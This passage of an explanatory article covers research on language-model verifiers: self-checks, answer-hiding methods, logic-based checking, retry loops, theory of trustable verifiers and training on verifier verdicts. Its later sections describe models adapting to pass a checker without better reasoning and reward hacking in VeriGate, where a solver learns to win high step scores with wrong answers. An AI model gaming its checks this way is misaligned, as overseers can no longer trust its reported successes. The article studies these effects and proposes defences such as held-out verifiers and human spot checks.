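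Misrouting is one of the easier blind spots to fix. A second model can choose the family without being shown the router's choice, and the system can send disagreements to a person. The second model should be different from the router, because accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 chose the right family for 98.4% of compositional problems, while GPT-4o-mini did for only 12.9%. But GPT-4.1 was right on just 56% of causal problems, so the system shouldn't automatically accept either model's choice. The three human experts agreed almost perfectly on the families, so a person could settle most disagreements quickly.

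A new model would not help if the shared fault is in the prompts. For example, CARENLI's causal prompts allow a baseline measurement in place of a control group. Somebody has to review the schema, preferably by testing it on problems with known answers where it might give a wrong one.

### Hiding the answer and solving again

If a verifier accepts wrong answers because it is swayed by reading them, hiding the answer should help. Jin and colleagues tested this by having the same model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer. The second attempt corrected only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers (8.3%). It repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it in 76% of cases, and made a different error or left the matter unresolved in the other 16%.

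They also compared several ways of using the same model as a verifier. The table gives averages over six models and five sets of questions. The share of right answers that the verifier accepted is calculated from the other published figures. The first row differs slightly from the 71% reported earlier because the paper's own figures vary.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Difference |
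|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 73% | 84% | 11 points |
| Solve again without the answer, then compare | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Strengthen the model's attention to the image (CausalLens) | 64% | 74% | 10 points |
| Describe the image first, then judge the answer | 59% | 74% | 16 points |
| Test a specific difference between two answers (MirageCheck) | 40% | 62% | 22 points |

Solving the problem again and comparing answers was the worst method, because the model repeated its mistake and the verifier treated the matching answers as confirmation. Describing the image before seeing the answer worked better, perhaps because the verifier could compare the answer with the description instead of a second answer.

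MirageCheck, the researchers' own method, uses the second answer to decide what to look for. It applies only to answers that the ordinary self-check has accepted:

1. The model solves the problem again without seeing the first answer.
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question is which side the shadow is on.
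3. A fresh call to the model answers that question from the image, without seeing either answer.
4. Another call decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which came first.

The system keeps its approval only if the observation supports the original answer. This method was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also rejected 38% of the right answers. That might be acceptable if a doctor reviews the rejections, but not if the system discards them. The method had no advantage on the hardest set of questions, where every method was close to chance.

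Nobody has tested MirageCheck on written premises, but its central idea applies to them too. In the ibuprofen example, one solver may answer that most participants over 65 had no stomach pain, while another answers that the report doesn't settle the matter. To decide between them, we can ask how many of the participants over 65 had stomach pain. A fresh call given only the report and this question should find that the report doesn't include that number. Answering this question is easier than judging the whole argument, and the solver's confident wording can't influence the answer.

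Having a *different* model solve the problem first should help more, but errors it shares with the solver still limit the method. Suppose the second model also fails on half of the questions the solver gets wrong. If the two models choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, as on HELM, comparing answers misses 30% of the solver's errors. If they chose at random among three wrong options, it would miss about 17%.

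Kim and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by using one model as the judge and its answers as the key for the others. This made models weaker than the judge look better than they were, because the key counted shared errors as right. It also made stronger models look worse, because the judge couldn't credit a correct answer when its own was wrong. Such a verifier is therefore least useful when the solver is the better model, which is often the case when people choose a small, cheap model to check a large one.

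### Outside tools and human spot checks

A tool can keep the verifier from sharing the solver's errors because the tool's answer doesn't come from a language model. A calculator will return 34 for 40 − 6 whatever the solver and verifier output. Looking up a standard dose in a drug's prescribing information has the same advantage. The benefit shrinks if a model writes the tool's input, since the model can leave out the same fact as the solver or, when the tool is a logic solver, mistranslate the problem.

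Jin and colleagues tested whether any correct outside fact would help, or only one that settles the question. They used 40 images in which a box marked one region, and asked whether its centre was left or right of the middle, or above or below it. Five verifiers judged a right and a wrong answer to each question:

| Fact supplied | Correct verdicts, out of 400 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| The coordinate that doesn't matter, such as the height for a left-or-right question | 44% |
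| The coordinate that settles the question | 57% |

Of the two coordinates, only the relevant one helped. Even with it, many verdicts were still wrong or unreadable, although a program could have compared that number with the midpoint and been right every time. When a fact settles the question by itself, a program should make the comparison.

The same lesson applies to retrieved documents. More pages about ibuprofen won't help a verifier decide what happened to the trial's older participants, but the trial's table of results by age might. The system will request that table only if some part of it checks whether age matters, and the solver skipped that check. A fixed schema can request the table every time, so it complements the tool.

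Human spot checks can reveal how common shared errors are, but they don't prevent them. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates against known answers for each pair of solver and judge. Reviewers need to check approved answers, because shared errors end up there. If they check only rejections, they will find false alarms but not errors that both models missed.

Finding a serious problem doesn't require a large sample. In the opening example, a random sample of 100 approved answers would contain about 8 wrong ones if the verifier misses 20% of the solver's errors, and about 21 if it misses 60%. By chance, the count would usually fall between 3 and 14 in the first case and between 13 and 29 in the second, so 100 answers would normally be enough to tell the two apart. With 20 answers, the expected counts are about 2 and 4, which are too close to distinguish the two cases reliably.

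A single sample can still hide a blind spot in one type of problem, such as CARENLI's compositional items, so it is better to draw some answers from each type. Reviewers should decide whether an answer is right before they see the verifier's verdict, which may sway them. Jin and colleagues did both when they checked the automatic labels used in their study. An expert judged 100 answers, 20 from each set of questions, without seeing the labels, and agreed with 98 of the labels.

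Reviewers can also share the models' blind spots. A person who doesn't know that metformin is dangerous in severe kidney disease will approve the same trace that both models accepted, so the people reviewing the sample need to know the subject. They also need to repeat the review whenever either model changes, since a new solver may make fewer errors overall but more of the kind the old verifier misses.

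## Using the verdict to repair, retry and train

After a verifier rejects a trace, a refiner can edit it, the solver can start again, or a person can take over. Developers can also use the verdicts to train the solver. Any of these can turn right answers into wrong ones, so a verifier that detects errors well doesn't necessarily improve the final answers.

### What the refiner adds in CARENLI

CARENLI's average accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 23.1% for direct answers and 22.5% for step-by-step reasoning without a schema. Almost all of the improvement came before the verifier ran, because the solvers had already reached 56.1% by following the schemas. Verification and refinement together added 0.7 points, and this small average hides larger changes in both directions:

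| Family | Solver alone | After refinement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 39.7% | 46.6% | +6.9 |
| Compositional | 23.7% | 25.7% | +2.0 |
| Epistemic | 69.6% | 62.7% | −6.9 |
| Risk | 91.6% | 92.3% | +0.7 |

Jullien and colleagues found that refinement raised causal accuracy by 5 to 10 points for every model. The causal prompts describe a specific fault, a missing comparison group, which may make it easier to notice and fix.

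Epistemic accuracy fell for all four models, and GPT-5.1's fell furthest, from 53.6% to 38.0%. The run with the correct family supplied was nearly a repeat of the main experiment for epistemic items, because the router already recognised at least 99.6% of them. In that run, accuracy again fell for three of the models, by 10 points for GPT-5.1, and rose by about 2 points for DeepSeek R1.

One possible cause is the contradictory last line of the epistemic verifier's prompt, which could leave the refiner without a critique. Nobody has tested this, although it would be easy to delete the line and run the 50 items again. Another possible cause is that the verifier is bad at these items. With GPT-5.1, its accuracy on them was 45.6%, whereas approving every answer would have scored 53.6%.

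The refiner changed the label on about 19% of all items but gained only 0.7 points, so most of those changes must have cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong label with another.

### Revised traces that pass the check

VeriCoT translates each step into logic, so its feedback can be more precise than a written critique. When a trace failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model its original steps, the formulas, the premises VeriCoT had added and the type of error at each step. The model rewrote its reasoning, and VeriCoT checked the new version.

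| Test set | Traces that passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Many more traces passed, but the number of right answers hardly changed. It fell by about seven out of 400 on ProofWriter and rose by about two out of 340 on BioASQ and five out of 367 on SARA. Adding a language model's comments on the premises gave similar results, with overall accuracies of 73.7% on ProofWriter, 80.5% on BioASQ and 81.0% on SARA.

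A pass was also weaker evidence of a right answer when it came after a revision. Only failed traces were revised, so the figures for the new passes can be calculated from the table. On ProofWriter, about 78% of the traces that passed only after revision had the right answer, compared with 94% of those that passed at the first attempt. On SARA the figures were about 84% and 87%. On BioASQ the revised traces did better (about 93% against 84%), but there were fewer than 30 of them. A system that reports "verified" should therefore record whether the trace passed before or after the model was given the verifier's feedback.

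The clearest sign that models adapt to the checker comes from a version of VeriCoT that could not supply missing premises. It passed 3.3% of ProofWriter traces before revision and 30.7% after, while the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 72.4%.

Revision is still useful when someone needs a checkable argument as well as an answer. On ProofWriter, the share of traces that both passed verification and had the right answer rose from 42.5% to 54.1%.

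### When a rejection is worth acting on

*Detection Is Not Enough* gives a formula for when acting on a rejection helps. Suppose a verifier flags *N* answers and a share *π* of them are wrong. The system replaces each flagged answer with a new attempt. This repairs a share *R* of the wrong answers and damages a share *D* of the right ones, so the number of right answers changes by

*N*(*πR* − (1 − *π*)*D*),

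which is positive only if

*π* > *D* / (*R* + *D*).

In the experiment, Llama 2 7B got 367 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions right at the first attempt. An automatic detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, so its precision *π* was 87.6%. The new attempts repaired only 58 of the 473 wrong answers (12.3%) and made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong (74.6%). At those rates, the detector needed a precision of 85.9% for retrying to break even. The net gain was eight questions, which could easily be due to chance. The best policy tested, which used further evidence to choose between the old and new answers, gained 15, which could also be due to chance.

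With the same 540 retries and the same repair rate, a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 questions, or 5 percentage points. Doubling the repair rate would have gained as much with the detector unchanged. Both estimates assume that a better detector would flag errors that are equally easy to repair. That may be wrong, since the errors this detector missed were often mistaken plans.

Repairs failed because the failed traces usually contained little worth keeping. At most 16% had a correct beginning followed by a false equation. The others went wrong in the first equation, or contained no false equation because the whole plan was mistaken. Repairing such a trace means solving the problem again, on a question the model has just got wrong. The damage rate fits this explanation, since a retry was right on about 25% of the questions the model had answered correctly, close to its overall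 accuracy of 28%. Telling the model what kind of mistake it had made helped a little. It recovered 18.5% of failed training questions with a diagnosis and 15.1% without one.

Llama 2 7B is a very weak model by current standards, and a stronger one would damage fewer right answers. But the formula holds for any model, and it helps explain CARENLI's results. The next table uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of CARENLI's hit rates.

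| Model | Answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that were wrong | Accuracy before and after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25% | 44% | 63.7% → 62.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 66% | 46.4% → 44.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 65% | 69.8% → 73.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 72% | 44.6% → 47.8% |

When DeepSeek R1 was the verifier, more than half of the answers it rejected were right, so it is unsurprising that refinement lowered accuracy. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 are more informative. Their rejections were equally precise, but refinement lowered accuracy with GPT-5.1 and raised it with GPT-4.1, a difference that the verifier's precision alone would not have predicted. By the formula, GPT-5.1's refiner must have damaged right answers at more than 1.9 times the rate at which it repaired wrong ones.

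The break-even precision depends on what happens after a rejection. If a pharmacist reviews the flagged answers, corrects 80% of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones, the verifier breaks even at a precision of 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. A verifier that is useless for triggering automatic retries can therefore still be good enough for choosing which cases a person reads, as long as that person has time for the false alarms.

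### Retrying until something passes

Many systems let the solver keep trying until the verifier approves an answer. The verifier rejects only the errors it can detect, so on a question the solver rarely gets right, the first approved answer is usually a mistake the verifier missed.

Suppose the solver gets a hard question right 2% of the time, and the verifier approves 90% of right traces and 30% of wrong ones. The chance that it approves any one attempt is

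0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.018 + 0.294 = 0.312,

and 0.294/0.312, or 94%, of the approved answers are wrong. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.688ⁿ:

| Attempts allowed | Nothing approved | Wrong answer approved | Right answer approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| 3 | 33% | 64% | 4% |
| 10 | 2% | 92% | 6% |

Within ten attempts, the verifier approves an answer 98% of the time. On this question, 94% of approved answers are wrong with or without retries, but retrying replaces nearly every acknowledged failure with an approved answer.

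Retrying also makes approvals less reliable across a mixture of questions. Suppose half the questions are like this one and the solver gets the other half right 70% of the time. With one attempt per question, 37% of approved answers are wrong. With up to ten attempts, 53% are wrong, because the hard questions now contribute about as many approvals as the easy ones. Needing several attempts is also a warning sign. In this example, an answer that passes on the third attempt is wrong 72% of the time, since most of the easy questions have already passed by then.

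Real attempts are not independent. If the solver and verifier tend to miss the same errors, the solver may make a mistake on the first attempt that the verifier misses. If the verifier explains its rejections, the solver can keep revising its answer until the stated fault is gone, possibly without fixing the reasoning. In both cases, a miss rate measured on first attempts is a poor guide to the quality of the loop's final output.

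### What guarantee a retry loop needs

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this problem mathematically. They assume that the learner chooses from a set *H* of candidate verifiers, at least one of which is perfect. The simplest goal is a verifier that makes mistakes on at most a share *ε* of traces from the same source as its training data. To achieve this with probability 1 − *δ*, the learner needs about

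(1/*ε*)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))

labelled traces, where |*H*| is the number of candidates. For a million candidates, a 5% error rate and 95% confidence, that is only about 340 traces.

This guarantee does not hold in a retry loop. It covers traces like those in the training data, but a solver that responds to rejections produces different ones. A verifier could have a 1% error rate on ordinary traces and make all its errors on the kind that a solver writes after two rejections.

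Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a *trustable* verifier. On most problems, it must accept no faulty traces, however the solver arrived at them, and still accept some correct ones. A verifier that approves 30% of wrong traces falls far short of this standard. One that approves 1% of the wrong traces on every problem also fails, because a wrong one will eventually get through after enough attempts.

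The amount of data a trustable verifier needs depends on what the data contain. If each training problem comes with all of its correct traces, and there are only a few, the number of problems needed still grows only with the logarithm of |*H*|. This is realistic for a puzzle with a handful of solutions. But a question about a trial report has many acceptable answers, worded differently, and the learner may see only one correct trace for each problem. In the worst case, the number of examples needed then grows with |*H*| itself, so a million candidates could require on the order of a million examples. This happens because, to be safe, the learner can accept a trace only if every remaining candidate accepts it, and each new example may eliminate just one candidate.

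The later paper *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) looks for a practical compromise by treating the verifier's two kinds of mistake separately. A *soundness* error is accepting a bad step, and a *completeness* error is rejecting a good one. In their system, the solver proposes one step at a time and tries again whenever the verifier rejects a step. After a fixed number of rejections, the system answers "I don't know".

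Checking each step before moving on can help a lot if the verifier is good. Suppose a solver has a 50% chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right. Without a verifier, it produces a correct trace about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries at each step, it succeeds 99% of the time. But if the verifier approves 90% of correct steps and 30% of incorrect ones, each approved step has a 75% chance of being correct, and only about 6% of finished traces have no errors (0.75¹⁰).

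Balcan and colleagues prove that the system's rate of wrong traces is at most its soundness error *ε*ₛ. They also bound how often it answers "I don't know":

(1 − *γ*) + *ε*_c + *ε*ₛ + *δ*

*γ* is the share of problems on which the solver has a reasonable chance of finding each next step, *ε*_c is the completeness error, and *δ* allows for bad luck in training. If the solver can't solve half of the problems, a sound system should decline to answer about half of them. A loop that must always return an answer can't decline, which is why the hard question above produced so many approved errors.

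The bound requires a perfect verifier to be among the candidates, and somebody must label the traces that the verifier's own decisions lead to during training. Recordings of a perfect verifier are not an adequate substitute. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which wrongly rejecting a good step makes the solver propose a particular bad one. A perfect verifier never makes that first mistake, so the bad step never appears in its recordings. A verifier that learned from them may wrongly reject the good step and then accept the bad one later in the same trace. No one has shown that a language model acting as a verifier meets the bound's conditions, so the theorem is better used as a guide to design than as assurance about an existing system.

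### Training on traces that pass

The verdicts can also be used in training. Feng and colleagues trained one version of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on randomly chosen reasoning traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another only on traces that VeriCoT had approved. They then trained the second version further with direct preference optimization (DPO), using pairs of one passing and one failing trace to make it more likely to write the kind that passed.

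| Training | BioASQ: passed | BioASQ: right | ProofWriter: passed | ProofWriter: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random traces | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Approved traces | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Approved traces, then DPO | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Training on approved traces raised accuracy by 3.8 points on ProofWriter and 1.2 points on BioASQ, compared with training on random traces. The BioASQ difference would be about four answers on a test of the size given earlier. Feng and colleagues did not report training results for SARA, the tax-law set. They attribute the gain to the higher share of right answers among approved traces. A developer with an answer key could get that benefit by checking each trace's answer against the key, so VeriCoT's filter is most useful where no key exists.

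The preference training repeated the pattern from revision. The model wrote more traces that VeriCoT could verify, but the accuracy of its answers changed little. The pass rate rose by about four points on both sets, while accuracy fell by 0.3 points on BioASQ and rose by 0.7 on ProofWriter.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the solver itself as a verifier. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving mathematics problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. Each batch of answers to judge contained equal numbers of right and wrong ones. In both cases, the researchers used an answer key to determine which answers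 were correct.

| Model | Accuracy after training to solve | After training to judge | After alternating the two | Average tokens, solving → judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 → 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 → 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 → 1,152 |

The models that had practised only judging were about as good at solving problems as the others, and their reasoning was much shorter. The 7B model needed about a quarter of the tokens, but it did worse on some of the harder sets. On AIME 2025 it scored 11.7%, compared with 18.1% for the copy that had practised solving, so shorter reasoning may reduce accuracy on problems that need long work.

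Training the models to solve problems did little to improve their ability to judge solutions. On solutions written by another model, the 1.5B model judged 45.6% correctly before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to judge. Training the 3B model to solve lowered its judging accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%. Even the best result, 69.5% for the 7B model, is low for a verifier whose approval people will rely on.

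Better judging also made retries more useful. Chen and colleagues had the 1.5B model answer each question many times, then combined a majority vote with the model's verdicts on its own answers. Adding the verdicts raised accuracy on three of four test sets for the copy trained to judge, and left the fourth unchanged. It mostly made little difference for the other copies, though it lowered their accuracy by 2 to 4 points on one set.

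These results are consistent with the evidence that models accept their own mistakes, because the training labels came from an answer key. The key identified which of the model's convincing answers were wrong, information that a model checking itself without training doesn't have. All the models were small and all the problems were mathematical, so it is unclear whether the same training would teach a model to notice a missing control group. The reward also depended only on final answers, so it gave no credit for rejecting a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

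### When the verifier's score becomes the target

Training a solver directly on a verifier's scores is riskier. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained models on mathematics using only one reward, the product of the scores a verifier gave to each step. The scores rose quickly, but the share of right answers barely changed. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to produce whatever scores well. For example, a tidy, numbered solution about circles inside squares received a high score despite a basic error in its reasoning and a wrong answer.

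The flat line is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a set of very hard problems on which every method, including the researchers' own, got almost nothing right. Two other results make the case better. On six ordinary benchmarks, the 1.5B model averaged about 10% after training on step scores and 25% after training on final answers. (The 7B model lost only about one point.) The researchers also had a second verifier, which took no part in the training, score the same outputs:

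| Training method | Score from the verifier used in training | Score from the second verifier | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores only | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The model trained on step scores scored more than twice as high with the verifier used in its training, but the other verifier gave it less than a quarter of VeriGate's score.

VeriGate's remedy is to use step scores only when every attempt at a problem is wrong. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the answer key provides no guidance if they all fail. With eight independent attempts by a solver that is right 2% of the time, this happens in 85% of cases (0.98⁸). When some attempts are right and others wrong, VeriGate uses the key. When it does use step scores, it compares each one with the average for that problem, so a habit that raises all the scores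 equally gives no advantage.

The 1.5B model averaged about 28% with VeriGate, compared with 25% for training on final answers alone. Most of the protection came from the rule about when to use the scores, since adding that rule to the method that had averaged 10% raised its average to 27%. However, the rule needs an answer key, and developers are most tempted to train on a verifier's scores when they don't have an answer key.

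A second verifier, like Agrawal and colleagues', can serve as a precaution when there is no answer key. If the training verifier's score rises and the second verifier's doesn't, the solver is probably learning to exploit the training verifier. The second verifier must not be used in training, including to select the traces the solver learns from. People should also label a sample of the final traces, because both verifiers may share a weakness that the solver has learned to exploit.
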